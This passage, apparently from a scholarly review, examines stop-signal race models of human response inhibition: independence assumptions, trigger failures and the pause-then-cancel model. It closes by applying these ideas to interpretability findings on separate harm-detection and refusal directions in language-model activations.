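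The fastest responses are evidence against a rival explanation, in which people stop at every signal, decide what it meant, and start again if they should have carried on. Stopping and restarting would also delay responses after signals people should ignore, without any sharing of capacity. Even the fastest responses were slower when such a signal had appeared, and they came only 150 to 200 milliseconds after it. Stopping in tasks like this usually takes 250 to 350 milliseconds, so people would not yet have finished stopping, let alone started again.

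The same account explains why ordinary stopping mostly escapes the problem. When there is only one signal, a person can prepare the rule "if tone, then stop" in advance, so she has almost nothing to decide when the tone sounds. The priority people give to stopping also matters. Verbruggen and McLaren (2016), in *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping*, describe earlier results in which failed stops were faster than go responses when most signals meant "stop", but hardly differed in speed when most signals were to be ignored. They take this to mean that people give stopping more capacity when they are likely to need it.

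Other experiments give similar evidence. Some of the people in Bissett's survey did both an ordinary task and one in which the signal applied to only one of the two keys. At short delays, their failed stops were 36 milliseconds slower than the preceding go responses in the ordinary task and 69 milliseconds slower in the selective one, though a Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether the tasks differed. *Restart errors reaction time of a two-step inhibition process*, a study of nine people who had to stop one or both of two movements, has a similar contrast. When both movements had to stop, failed stops were faster than go responses, at 405 milliseconds against 464 in one condition. When only one had to stop, they were faster in only some conditions.

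Marc, Giuffrida and colleagues (2026), in *The Difficulty in Numerical Computation Impacts Motor Decisions in a Stop‐Signal Task*, varied how hard the decision was. Their 32 participants first saw two equal numbers, such as 5 and 5. When one of them rose, say to 7, participants had to release the mouse button on that side. If the same number then dropped, say to 3, they had to keep the button down, but if it rose again they still had to release it. Numbers that are close together are harder to compare, so a small drop was a harder stop signal than a large one.

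With a drop of one, 18 of the 32 participants had slower failed stops than go responses. The number fell to 15 with a drop of two, 12 with a drop of three or four, and 8 with a drop of five. Group averages hid much of this. With a drop of one, the hardest level, failed stops averaged 550 milliseconds and go responses 571, the order the race model predicts, even though more than half of the participants had the opposite order.

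Marc's group is cautious about the cause. A second rise, which meant "carry on", delayed the button release by more than 100 milliseconds, but the delay was about the same for both number gaps they used on those trials. They attribute it to a brief automatic pause that follows any such signal. Capacity sharing may therefore explain why violations increase with difficulty, but not all of the slowing.

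### What researchers did about the violations

These researchers doubted the SSRT estimate, or the model behind it, but none concluded that people lack a stop process. Their participants did stop on many trials, and the violations concern how stopping interacts with responding.

Some researchers decided not to calculate SSRT. Verbruggen and Logan gave no SSRTs for their 2015 experiments and relied instead on the time people took to press the replacement key, which they could measure directly. Marc and colleagues estimated SSRT only for the 22 participants who did not repeatedly fail the check. Their SSRT fell from 335 milliseconds at the hardest comparison to 280 at the easiest. The drawback of leaving people out is that those who remain may be the ones who found the decision easy.

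Experimenters can also try to avoid the conditions in which violations occur. Bissett and colleagues suggest using delays of at least 200 milliseconds, or a single signal that always means "stop", but they don't regard either as a full solution. Participants who learn that the signal never comes early may start waiting for it, and researchers who exclude short-delay trials after collecting the data lose the most data from people who respond fast and stop slowly.

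The remaining option is to change the model. Bissett's group wants a model in which the stop signal can alter the go process. Weigard, Matzke and colleagues take that approach to the children's data in *Cognitive process modeling of context independence violations in the ABCD Study*. Colonius and colleagues would rather keep context independence and allow go and stop times to depend on each other, which can produce the same slow failed stops.

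## Why a good fit does not prove independence

The independent race usually fits ordinary stopping well, and the fourth premise treats a good fit as evidence that the two runners are independent. Its weakness is that no trial reveals both finishing times. When the participant presses the key, the psychologist learns when the go process finished, but only that the stop process would have finished later. When the participant stops, the psychologist observes neither finishing time. Different pairings of go and stop times within trials can therefore produce exactly the same data.

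### Three races with the same results

An invented example needs only two possible times for each process. The go process finishes 400 or 500 milliseconds after the arrow, equally often. The tone comes at 250 milliseconds and the stop process takes 200 or 300, so it finishes at 450 or 550. The times could pair up in any of these ways:

- In the independent version, the stop process finishes at 450 or 550 equally often, whatever the go process does.
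- In the negative version, the stop process always finishes at 550 when the go process finishes at 400. When the go process finishes at 500, the stop process finishes at 450 or 550 equally often. Fast going tends to come with slow stopping.
- In the positive version, the stop process always finishes at 450 when the go process finishes at 400, and again at 450 or 550 equally often when the go process finishes at 500. Fast going tends to come with fast stopping.

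In all three versions, the participant responds at 400 milliseconds on half of the stop trials, responds at 500 on a quarter, and stops on the remaining quarter. A go process that finishes at 400 beats either stop time, so the data are the same whichever stop time it is paired with. But the average stop time is 500 milliseconds in the independent version, 525 in the negative version and 475 in the positive version. All three also pass the failed-stop check, because failed stops average 433 milliseconds, which is less than the 450 average for go responses.

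The data do set some limits on when the stop process finished. It must have finished before 500 milliseconds on the quarter of trials without a response, and after 500 on the quarter with a response at 500. On the other half, it could have finished before or after 500, so the probability that it finishes by 500 is between 25% and 75%. Its mean finishing time has no upper limit unless the psychologist assumes one. If the stop process finished at 2,000 milliseconds whenever the go process finished at 400, she would see the same responses.

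### Competing causes of death

Statisticians face the same problem when they study mortality. An animal with two diseases dies of whichever kills it first, so an experimenter never learns the age at which the other would have killed it. To estimate how long animals would live without one of the diseases, researchers usually assumed that the two potential ages at death were independent. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that data on age and cause of death can't confirm that assumption.

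For any set of results, the proof constructs an independent model that fits, however the real diseases interact. The model's death rate for each disease at each age is the observed rate of deaths from that disease divided by the proportion of animals still alive. Two independent diseases with these death rates would produce the same number of deaths from each cause at every age as the real ones. Since an independent model always fits, Tsiatis concluded that a good fit "cannot be considered as any kind of confirmation" of independence.

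The resulting errors can be large. In Tsiatis's example, the probability that the first disease would kill an animal only after age t₁, and the second only after age t₂, is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ sets the strength of the dependence. If only the first disease existed, 37% of animals would survive to age 10 (the units are arbitrary). An analyst who assumes independence would calculate 14% if δ is 0.02, and a quarter of 1% if δ is 0.1, even though the model fits the deaths perfectly in both cases. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, describe the same difficulty for a machine that can break down in two ways. They also cite limits, which Peterson derived, on what the data allow for each hidden distribution. The range of 25% to 75% in the invented example is a limit of this kind.

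Unlike the mortality researchers, psychologists never observe when a successful stop happened. But they also have trials without a tone, in which the go process runs alone, which is like having some animals with only one disease. If context independence holds, go times have the same distribution on trials with a tone as on these trials. An independent race has to use that distribution, so it can fail to fit, and a failure would be evidence against stochastic independence. A good fit rules out the dependent races that would have produced different data, but those that would have produced the same data remain possible.

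### One delay and many delays

Colonius and colleagues derive exactly what one delay reveals about the stop process if context independence holds:

P(T_stop ≤ s − *d* | T_go = s) = 1 − P(respond at delay *d*) × f_failed(s) / f(s).

The left side is the probability that the stop process has finished by time s, on trials where the go process finishes at s. On the right side, f is again the density of go times and f_failed is the density of response times on failed stops, so a psychologist can estimate everything on that side.

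In the invented example, half of the go times are 400 milliseconds, and half of the stop trials end in a response at 400. None of the fast responses were stopped, so the probability of stopping at 400 is 0. The other half of the go times are 500 milliseconds, but only a quarter of the stop trials end in a response at 500, so the probability of stopping at 500 is one half. One delay gives only a single point on the distribution of stop times for each go time.

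A second delay can distinguish the three versions. If the tone comes at 150 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 350 or 450, and the fast go process no longer always wins.

| Version | Mean stop time | Response rate, tone at 250 ms | Response rate, tone at 150 ms | Mean of inhibition function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 250 ms | 75% | 25% | 200 ms |
| Negative | 275 ms | 75% | 50% | 175 ms |
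| Positive | 225 ms | 75% | 0% | 225 ms |

A psychologist who observed the negative version at both delays could reject independence. If stopping were independent, the results with the tone at 250 milliseconds would imply that it takes 250 milliseconds or less on half of the trials, but the results with the tone at 150 milliseconds would imply that it always takes longer than 250 milliseconds.

This reasoning also assumes that changing the stop-signal delay does not change how long the processes take or how they are related, an assumption Colonius and colleagues call SSD invariance. If this and context independence both hold, each new delay gives another point on the distribution of stop times for every go time. With enough delays and enough data, a psychologist could work out that distribution for each go time, at least for stop times no longer than the go time, and see whether the distributions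 differ. In practice, even the simpler calculation that assumes independence requires unrealistic amounts of data.

If SSD invariance fails, an independent race can again be fitted to each delay separately. Suppose stopping always took 300 milliseconds when the tone came at 150, but took 200 or 300 equally often when it came at 250. An independent race with those stop times would reproduce the negative version's results at both delays. Such a failure is plausible, since Bissett's group suggested that short delays might be special to explain the violations they found.

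Mortality researchers have a similar way to address this problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, under certain conditions, Tsiatis's result no longer applies if researchers also measure variables that affect the risks. These conditions cover two common families of models. The stop-signal delay is loosely comparable to such a variable because it is a known quantity that makes one of the runners start later.

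The average stop time is much easier to recover than the pairing. The mean method subtracts one average from another, and the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages whether or not the quantities are related. In the table, subtracting the last column from the mean go time of 450 milliseconds gives the correct stop time for all three versions. The mean method therefore requires context independence and SSD invariance but not stochastic independence, so an accurate SSRT is no evidence that the race is independent.

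### Building dependence into the model

*Paradox resolved* (Colonius and Diederich, 2018) proposed a race with perfect negative dependence, in which a faster go process on a trial always means a slower stop process. Colonius and colleagues report that this model, like the independent race, never predicts failed stops that are slower than go responses.

A model in which go and stop times are independent can predict similar results to one in which they are strongly dependent. Suppose the invented participant from the earlier sections has go times spread evenly between 400 and 600 milliseconds, and this time has stop times spread evenly between 200 and 260. Under perfect negative dependence, a go time of 400 always comes with a stop time of 260, 500 with 230, and 600 with 200. With the tone at 250 milliseconds, she responds on 42% of stop trials, compared with 40% if the two times were independent.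 Failed stops average 442 milliseconds in both cases. With the tone at 270, she responds on exactly 50% of stop trials under either model. The two response rates never differ by more than nine percentage points at any delay, which would be hard to detect in a session with 50 stop trials spread over several delays.

The 2023 paper extends this approach to other kinds of dependence by using copulas. A copula is a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one:

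P(T_go ≤ s and T_stop ≤ t) = C(F_go(s), F_stop(t)).

F_go(s) is the probability that the go process takes no longer than s, and F_stop(t) is the same for the stop process. Writing these probabilities as u and v, independence is the copula C(u, v) = uv. One of the alternatives in the paper, the Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern copula, is

C(u, v) = uv[1 + δ(1 − u)(1 − v)],

where δ is between −1 and 1. Consider the probability that both processes are faster than their own medians, so that u and v are both 0.5. It is 25% under independence, about 31% if δ is 1, and about 19% if δ is −1. The distributions of go and stop times stay the same throughout, and only the way they pair up changes.

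Colonius and colleagues also worked out which kinds of dependence the failed-stop check would miss. Failed stops are faster than go responses if, the later the go process finishes, the less likely the stop process is to still be running at that moment. This is true of independent races and of races in which slower going comes with faster stopping. It can also be true when slower going comes with slower stopping. If both times follow bell curves, the order reverses only when the correlation between them, multiplied by the ratio of the stop times' spread to the go times' spread, is more than 1.

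In the paper's example of slow failed stops, the main components of the go and stop times had standard deviations of 37 and 60 milliseconds. If both times followed bell curves of those widths, the check would detect a correlation between them only if it exceeded 0.62. If stop times varied less than go times, no correlation would be high enough to detect. Data can therefore pass the check even when slow going and slow stopping strongly tend to occur together.

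A researcher who knows the right copula can recover a unique distribution of stop times from the data. But the data do not, in general, identify how strongly the go and stop times depend on each other. Researchers can sometimes estimate this dependence by assuming particular families for the copula and for the go and stop times. Standard race models assume the independence copula instead.

Colonius and colleagues have a further reason for relaxing stochastic independence rather than context independence. In a related task, where people respond to either of two signals, Miller showed that a race model without context independence can explain any set of reaction times. They argue that the same applies to stopping, where researchers observe even less. A model that puts no limits on how the tone can change the go process makes no testable predictions. Models that specify how the tone changes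 the go process, including the kind Bissett's group wants, are still testable.

### Neurons that inhibit one another

The paradox in Colonius and Diederich's *Paradox resolved* comes from recordings of brain activity during eye movements. In this version of the task, often called countermanding, a monkey prepares to shift its gaze to a target and sometimes has to keep looking at the centre instead. Researchers have recorded two kinds of neurons in the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, two areas that control gaze. Movement neurons become active before the eyes move, and fixation neurons are active while they stay still. The two kinds inhibit each other. If movement neurons carry out the go process and fixation neurons the stop process, the two processes should be far from independent, yet behaviour in the task fits a model in which they race independently.

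Boucher and colleagues addressed this puzzle in 2007 with the interactive race model. As *Production, Control, and Visual Guidance of Saccadic Eye Movements* describes it, the model has one go unit and one stop unit. Each accumulates noisy activation over time, and the eyes move when the go unit's activation reaches a threshold. In outline, at each moment

growth of go activation = input − β × stop activation + noise,

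where β is the strength with which the stop unit inhibits the go unit. The network reproduced both the behaviour and the pattern of neural activity, but only if this inhibition was delayed and powerful.

The invented participant's original figures show why the timing of inhibition matters. Go times ranged from 400 to 600 milliseconds, the tone came at 250 and the stop time was 230. Suppose the stop unit has no effect for the first 220 milliseconds after the tone, then shuts down the go unit within 10. Responses due before 470 milliseconds escape without being slowed, and only those due between 470 and 480 could be slowed without being stopped. In an independent race, all responses due before 480 would escape, so seven-eighths of those responses are exactly as fast as that model predicts. If the stop unit instead began to inhibit the go unit weakly 50 milliseconds after the tone, it would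 slow all of them.

Most of the stopping time in this model passes before the two units interact, so their finishing times can be almost independent even though stopping consists entirely of one unit inhibiting the other. This is a separate objection to the fourth premise, because even if researchers could establish that the finishing times are independent, the mechanisms behind them might still affect each other directly. To show that two parts of a language model don't affect each other, researchers would therefore need evidence about the parts themselves.

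Neural recordings can also make a failed check harder to interpret. In *Visual salience of the stop signal affects the neuronal dynamics*, Pani, Giarrocco and colleagues (2018) trained two monkeys to reach for a target and to stop when a cue changed colour. The monkeys failed to stop on 48% of trials when the change was easy to see, 64% when it was moderately hard and 74% when it was hard. Data from the easy signal passed the failed-stop check, but data from the other two sometimes failed it, possibly because a signal still being processed was slowing the reach.

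Pani's group looked for that interference in the dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in preparing reaches. If the stop process had held the movement back, activity just before the reach should have been lower on failed stops than on comparable trials without a stop signal. They found no difference in either monkey, at any level of difficulty. Their other explanation is that when stopping takes longer, slower responses also occur despite the stop signal, which makes failed stops harder to distinguish from go responses. The study covered only one brain area and averaged activity over many trials, so interference elsewhere remains possible.

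In *Inhibitory control in mind and brain 2.0*, Logan, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) proposed blocked-input models as an alternative to the interactive race. In these models, stopping cuts off the input to the go unit. The input in the equation above falls to zero, so activation stops growing without the stop unit having to suppress it. Blocked-input models fitted the behaviour as well as the interactive race did, and they matched some of the neural recordings better. The behaviour alone therefore could not show whether stopping suppresses the go unit or cuts off its input.

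In the later version of the model, these two influences work together. According to *Cognitive Control and Automatic Interference in Mind and Brain*, the stop signal first restores input to the fixation unit, and then the brain blocks input to the movement unit. The first step is so fast that it is probably an automatic reaction to something appearing on the screen, while the second is deliberate control. The paper argues that countermanding models have tended to merge automatic and deliberate influences in their early visual signals. The race model's single stop process may therefore cover two events with different causes.

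Researchers also still use the interactive race model. In *Countermanding Perceptual Decision-Making* (2020), Middlebrooks, Zandbelt and colleagues had monkeys make a visual decision that they sometimes had to cancel. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex accumulated evidence for a choice, and a stop signal could interrupt that accumulation. A race between several response units and a stop unit explained the results, provided that the units could interact.

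## Noticing the signal and cancelling the action

The second premise treats harm detection and refusal execution as the two runners in a race. The similar pair in human stopping is noticing the tone and cancelling the key press. But both of these belong to the stop process, and a person has to notice the tone before she can cancel, so the two don't race each other. The race model's two independence assumptions therefore don't cover the relation between noticing and cancelling.

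SSRT doesn't separate the two steps either. The invented participant's 230 milliseconds could be 100 for noticing and 130 for cancelling, or 150 and 80. With either split, she would respond on the same share of trials at any given delay. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend a conspicuous stop signal so that differences in SSRT are less likely to come from perception, but this keeps the noticing step short without measuring it.

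### Making the signal harder to notice

One way to study noticing is to change only the signal. Haque, Segreti and colleagues (2024), in *Attentional spatial cueing of the stop-signal*, had 12 people watch a bar move towards one of two circles and press a key when it stopped. The stop signal was a grey asterisk inside one of the circles, usually the one the bar had approached. SSRT averaged 210 milliseconds when the asterisk appeared in that circle and 265 when it appeared in the other. People had to cancel the same key press in both cases, so the obvious explanation is that they took about 55 milliseconds longer to notice an asterisk in the unexpected place.

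With a delay of 100 milliseconds, people failed to stop on 21% of trials when the asterisk appeared in the expected circle and 44% when it didn't. With a delay of 450 milliseconds, the location made no difference. Haque and colleagues suggest that the bar's effect on attention wears off quickly. But go responses took only 441 milliseconds on average, so a signal at 450 milliseconds usually came too late to stop them. A 44% failure rate is also high for such an early signal, and people may have missed some of the signals altogether.

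People usually stop faster for a sound than for a visual signal. According to a review by Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), *Has stopping stopped made sense?*, recent work found this only when the go signal was visual. When the go signal was a sound, people stopped faster for a visual signal. Noticing the stop signal therefore seems to take longer when the same sense is still processing the go signal. This is another way the go and stop processes may depend on each other.

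In the monkey experiment from the previous section, Pani and colleagues measured when activity in the premotor cortex began to fall on successful stops. The fall began 136 milliseconds after the easy signal, 214 after the moderately hard one and 218 after the hard one, so the harder signals delayed the first sign of cancelling in that area by roughly 80 milliseconds. Activity also fell at most half as steeply after the harder signals as after the easy one. Poor visibility appeared to make cancelling slower as well as later, and the steepness of the fall predicted SSRT at least as well as its onset did.

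### Signals that never start the stop process

Sometimes a stop signal doesn't start the stop process. Psychologists call this a trigger failure, and under the standard methods it looks like slow stopping.

Suppose the invented participant misses one tone in ten. Her go times are again spread evenly between 400 and 600 milliseconds, the tone comes at 250, and stopping takes her 230. She still responds on 40% of the trials where she notices the tone, but she responds on all the trials where she misses it, because nothing competes with the go process. Her overall response rate on trials with a tone is 0.9 × 40% + 10%, or 46%. The 46th percentile of her go times is 492 milliseconds, so the integration method gives an SSRT of 242. The missed tones raise the estimate by 12 milliseconds, even though she cancels as quickly as before.

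The error is much larger at short delays. When the tone comes at 100 milliseconds, the stop process finishes at 330, well before her fastest key press, so she would never respond if she noticed every tone. Because she misses a tenth of them, she responds on 10% of trials, and the estimated SSRT is 320 milliseconds. Missed signals may partly explain why Bissett's group got shorter SSRTs when they excluded short delays.

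Short delays can also reveal trigger failures. Verbruggen and colleagues suggest adding trials on which the stop signal coincides with the go signal. Someone who triggers the stop process on these trials should nearly always stop, so a response suggests that the process was not triggered. Researchers need to exclude these trials when calculating SSRT. The brain may also stop an action somewhat differently when the two signals coincide.

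Missed tones also show up as late responses. If the participant really needed 242 milliseconds to stop, she would make no responses later than 492 milliseconds on stop trials. If she misses a tenth of the tones, about 5% of her stop trials end in a response later than that. But a stop process that is occasionally very slow would also let late responses through.

Matzke, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Failures of cognitive control or attention?*, dealt with this by assuming a shape for the go and stop times, a bell curve with a long right-hand tail, and adding a probability *p* that the stop process never starts:

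P(respond at delay *d*) = *p* + (1 − *p*) × P(the go process wins at delay *d*).

They fitted this model to two older datasets with a total of 27 people with schizophrenia and 43 without. The patients had longer SSRTs, a result researchers had generally taken as a sign of weak inhibition. By the model's estimate, the patients failed to trigger the stop process on about 17.5% of stop trials and the comparison group on about 8.5%. Allowing for these failures reduced the difference in SSRT between the groups from 31 milliseconds to 25 in one dataset and from 70 to 40 in the other.

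The remaining difference was a shift of the patients' whole distribution of stop times, with little change in its slow tail. Matzke and colleagues attribute such a shift to slow processing of the signal and a longer tail to slow cancelling, so they concluded that the patients' problem was largely or entirely one of attention. This conclusion is less convincing than the finding about trigger failures, because it depends on simulations with a different model of response times and other researchers interpret the same two features in the opposite way. Weber and colleagues discuss a study of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whose stop times had a longer tail but no shift. They take the tail as evidence of lapses in attention, and the absence of a shift as evidence that stopping itself was no slower.

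A trigger failure may also happen after someone notices the signal. The tones were loud enough that the patients almost certainly heard them, and Matzke's group accepts that the patients might have detected the signal but failed to start cancelling. The probability *p* includes both missed signals and signals that someone registers without starting to cancel. Similarly, a harmful answer from a language model could mean that the model didn't detect the harm, or that it did but didn't start to refuse.

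Researchers can count trigger failures without a model of this kind. Hannah, Muralidharan and Aron (2022), in *Failing to attend versus failing to stop*, replaced the key press with a mouse movement that took about 400 milliseconds, which left people enough time to stop partway. If the cursor still reached the target, the researchers assumed that the stop process had never started. Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025), in *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, used this criterion with 20 people and found trigger failures on 2.8% of stop trials, much lower than Matzke's estimate of 8.5% for people without schizophrenia. The tasks aren't equivalent, though, because someone who notices the signal very late can still interrupt a long reach but can't take back a key press.

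### Timing the muscle

Researchers can also time the end of the stopping process in the muscle that presses the key. On about half of the successful stops in Jana, Hannah and colleagues' *Temporal cascade of frontal, motor and muscle processes underlying human action-stopping* (2020), this muscle had begun to contract even though no key press followed. Electrodes on the skin picked up a burst of activity about half as strong as usual. The bursts were larger when the stop signal came later, as expected if stopping interrupts a response that is building up. Researchers can use the moment a burst starts to fade as the cancelling time for that trial, whereas SSRT can't give a time for a single trial.

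In 42 people, the bursts began to fade an average of 147 milliseconds after the stop signal, while SSRT was 207 milliseconds. Jana and colleagues attribute most of the 60-millisecond gap to the delay between the muscle's contraction and the key press. Go times include that delay, so an SSRT calculated from them does too. When they recalculated SSRT from the start of muscle activity and counted the partial bursts as failed stops, it came to 157 milliseconds. More than a quarter of an ordinary SSRT may therefore not be time spent noticing the signal or cancelling the action.

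To find earlier signs of stopping, Jana's group applied magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of 17 people. Each pulse makes a muscle twitch, and a smaller twitch means the motor system is less ready to move. The group measured twitches in the arm that people were not using for the task. On successful stops, the twitches began to shrink about 140 milliseconds after the signal, so stopping had suppressed movement well beyond the responding hand. In two more experiments, with 24 people in all, the group recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Short bursts of beta waves (13 to 30 cycles per second) appeared over the right frontal part of the brain about 120 milliseconds after the signal on average.

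These results suggest frontal activity at 120 milliseconds, general suppression of movement at 140, declining muscle activity at 160 and an SSRT of about 220. The step from brain to muscle is well supported, because a signal takes about 23 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the hand. The evidence for the frontal step is much weaker. People whose beta bursts came early tended to cancel early, but bursts occurred on only about 15% of successful stops, and the muscle began to relax at the same time with or without one. Jana and colleagues think that scalp recordings are too noisy to catch most bursts. Even if they are right, the recordings show roughly when cancelling reaches the muscle but not when noticing ends.

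They also found that people with more trigger failures, as estimated by a model like Matzke's, tended to cancel later (a correlation of 0.57), and suggested that triggering and cancelling may depend on each other. Inattention could also explain the correlation, because the muscle time is measured from the stop signal and so includes the time taken to notice it. An inattentive person might miss some signals and notice the rest late, but cancel as quickly as anyone else after noticing.

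### A pause before the cancellation

Noticing the signal and cancelling the action may not be fully separate steps. Sudden events tend to make people hold still for a moment, even when they don't need to stop. If noticing a tone suppresses movement by itself, some of the cancelling happens as part of the noticing.

Diesburg and Wessel (2021), in *The Pause-then-Cancel model of human action-stopping*, make this the first of two stages. They adapted the idea from Schmidt and Berke's *A Pause-then-Cancel model of stopping* (2017), which drew on recordings from rats' basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help start and stop movements. In the pause stage, any striking event briefly suppresses movement in general, through a fast route from the cortex to a part of the basal ganglia called the subthalamic nucleus. This gives a slower route time to shut off the particular action in the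 cancel stage.

The rat recordings show the sequence on a much shorter timescale. Neurons in the subthalamic nucleus responded about 15 milliseconds after the stop signal, whether or not the rat stopped. Neurons one step further along responded at 35 milliseconds, but only when the rat stopped. The neurons that Schmidt and Berke think carry out the cancelling responded at 60 to 80 milliseconds, and didn't respond on trials without a stop signal. In people, *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway recruitment* (Sebastian, Forstmann and Matzke, 2025) connects trigger failures with the fast route.

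Tatz, Soh and Wessel (2021), in *Common and Unique Inhibitory Control Signatures of Action-Stopping and Attentional Capture*, tested the model with two equally striking signals. An arrow showed people which foot pedal to press, and on some trials it turned magenta for "stop" or cyan for "carry on" (the colours were swapped for other participants). Magnetic pulses over the motor cortex made a resting hand twitch, and smaller twitches indicated more suppression. After 150 milliseconds, both signals had reduced the twitches by about the same amount, but after 175 the stop signal had reduced them more. In a second experiment, with finger responses, muscle activity dipped about 150 milliseconds after either signal, then picked up again if people were supposed to carry on.

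These results divide "noticing" into two events. People can register that something has changed before they work out that the change means "stop", and their movements are already suppressed at the first event. But the experiments may exaggerate how automatic this suppression is. Weber and colleagues object that people who know they might have to stop can choose to stop at every signal and then decide whether to continue. By Tatz and colleagues' own classification, 19 of the 28 people in the first experiment and 19 of the 20 in the second used this strategy. When a signal of this kind appears in a task that never requires stopping, it interrupts people's responses less.

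Ray Chaudhuri's group disputes the need for a second stage. They looked again at the 17 people from Jana's magnetic-pulse experiment and measured when muscle activity ended, not just when it began to fade. On average it ended 201 milliseconds after the stop signal, 17 milliseconds before SSRT, so the brain's command to the muscle must have ended at about 177 milliseconds. In the reaching task, when people stopped before the arm moved, the muscle was quiet 97 milliseconds before SSRT. General suppression had begun by about 150 milliseconds in both tasks. They concluded that this suppression is enough to stop a movement, which would make a separate cancel stage unnecessary.

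Researchers also disagree about what individual brain signals mean. The P3 is a wave over the front and centre of the scalp roughly 300 milliseconds after a stop signal. Tatz's group found that it was larger after stop signals than after signals to carry on, and took it as the mark of the cancel stage. Jana's group thinks a signal that late is more likely to reflect monitoring of what has just happened. The role of the right inferior frontal cortex is also disputed. Jana and colleagues treat it as the likely source of the command to stop, whereas Matzke and colleagues think it registers important signals in these tasks. Weber and colleagues cite brain scans in which it was active after both stop signals and signals to carry on, while the presupplementary motor area was active only after stop signals. Activity in the inferior frontal cortex is therefore hard to treat as a sign of cancelling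 alone.

The muscle recordings are strong evidence against a cancel stage as late as the P3, but weaker evidence against an earlier one. The two colours in Tatz's experiment already had different effects at 175 milliseconds, close to when Ray Chaudhuri's group thinks the command to the muscle ended. The comparison is rough because Tatz's participants were stopping a foot. The recordings in people also can't rule out a contribution from the slower route through the basal ganglia. However, Tatz, Carlson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping*, acknowledge that researchers have found few if any signs of a cancel process in the motor system. Supporters of the model have since proposed that the second stage "retunes" movement, which could mean cancelling it or changing it into another.

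### Sternberg's additive-factors method

An older method, which the psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed in 1969, tests for separate stages without locating the boundary between them. Suppose a task consists of two stages, one after the other, so that the total time is the sum of the two. If one change to the task lengthens only the first stage and another lengthens only the second, making both changes should lengthen the total by the sum of the two delays. If both changes affect the same stage, the combined delay will often be larger or smaller than that sum.

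For stopping, an experimenter could make the signal dimmer, which should affect noticing, and have people respond with a foot instead of a hand, which should affect only what comes after noticing. (In Tatz's two experiments, SSRT was 323 milliseconds for feet and 259 for hands.) These invented SSRTs fit the additive pattern:

| | Hand | Foot |
|---|---|---|
| Bright signal | 230 ms | 290 ms |
| Dim signal | 270 ms | 330 ms |

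Dimming the signal adds 40 milliseconds for either limb, and using the foot adds 60 with either signal. The experimenter tests for this pattern by calculating the interaction, which is the effect of dimming for the foot minus its effect for the hand. Here it is (330 − 290) − (270 − 230) = 0. If the foot's time with the dim signal were 360 instead, the interaction would be 30 milliseconds, and she would suspect that the two changes affect a common stage.

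The method assumes that each stage starts only when the one before it has finished. It also assumes that each experimental change affects how long a single stage takes without changing its output. A dim signal that led to a weaker command to stop would violate the second assumption, even if the command came from a separate stage. Researchers could apply the method to a language model, but they would need evidence that these assumptions hold there too.

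The method does not assume that the durations of the stages are independent. As with the mean method, the averages add up even if slow noticing always comes with slow cancelling, so additive delays can't show that noticing and cancelling are statistically independent. A stricter version of the test is to check whether the changes also have additive effects on the variance of the total time, as they should if the durations are independent. But SSRT is usually a single average, so it has no variance to test. Even if the delays add up, cancelling in a sequence like this can't start until noticing has finished.

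Both additive delays and interactions can mislead. In 1979 James McClelland showed that processes which pass on partial results continuously, before they finish, can also produce nearly additive delays. An interaction may mean only that one of the changes affected two stages. This may have happened with Pani's monkeys, where a less visible signal seemed to affect both when cancelling began and how fast it proceeded. But the apparent change in speed could come from averaging. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that in muscle recordings, averaging over trials whose timing varies makes a sharp drop look gradual. If the less visible signals made the onset of cancelling more variable, the average would fall less steeply even if the drop on each trial was as sharp as before.

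A finding of no interaction also requires precise data. The calculation combines four SSRTs, so if each has a standard error of 6 milliseconds and the errors are unrelated, the interaction has a standard error of 12 milliseconds. An interaction of 10 or 15 milliseconds could easily go undetected.

Trigger failures add a problem specific to stopping. Suppose people miss a tenth of the dim signals and none of the bright ones, and their go times are spread over 200 milliseconds for the hand and 400 for the foot. With a staircase that keeps the response rate at 50%, the missed signals add about 11 milliseconds to the estimated SSRT for the hand and 22 for the foot. If dimming really adds 40 milliseconds for both, it will appear to add 51 for the hand and 62 for the foot. The experimenter might conclude from this 11-millisecond interaction that noticing and cancelling share a stage, when the missed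 signals produced it.

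## Harm and refusal as two directions in activation space

Psychologists have to infer the processes of noticing a stop signal and cancelling an action from reaction times, muscle activity and brain recordings. Interpretability researchers can look for harm detection and refusal execution in a model's activations, and several groups have found a separate direction for each. This work provides most of the support for the second premise, that the two processes race each other. The directions differ, but a wide angle between them is weak evidence that the processes are independent.

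### One request read at two tokens

Most of these studies find directions with the same formula, the difference of means. At a chosen layer and token, researchers compute

v = (average of h over harmful requests) − (average of h over harmless requests),

where *h* is the activation, and then usually scale *v* to length one. To measure how strongly a new request activates the direction, they take the dot product h·v, or the cosine similarity between *h* and *v*. Either number can serve as the request's reading along that direction.

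The formula gives a different direction for each layer and token. Arditi's group had applied it at the template markers after the request. Zhao and colleagues also applied it at the last token of the request, such as "cake" in "Tell me how to make a cake". They chose these two positions because chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the markers after the request were missing, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those markers. The markers add no information about the request, so any difference between the two positions must come from what the model computes there.

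Arditi's comparison couldn't separate harm from refusal, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests. Zhao's group therefore also collected harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. None of these requests used a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The researchers averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and, separately, for accepted harmless ones. Then they checked which average was closer to the activations for the requests the model had handled wrongly.

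| Model's mistake | Closer average at the last token of the request | Closer average at the last template marker |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a harmful request | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Refused a harmless request | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the last token of the request, the mistakes tended to group by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template marker they tended to group by the model's response. Tests also covered the other template markers and the tokens just before the end of the request, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the request's last token.

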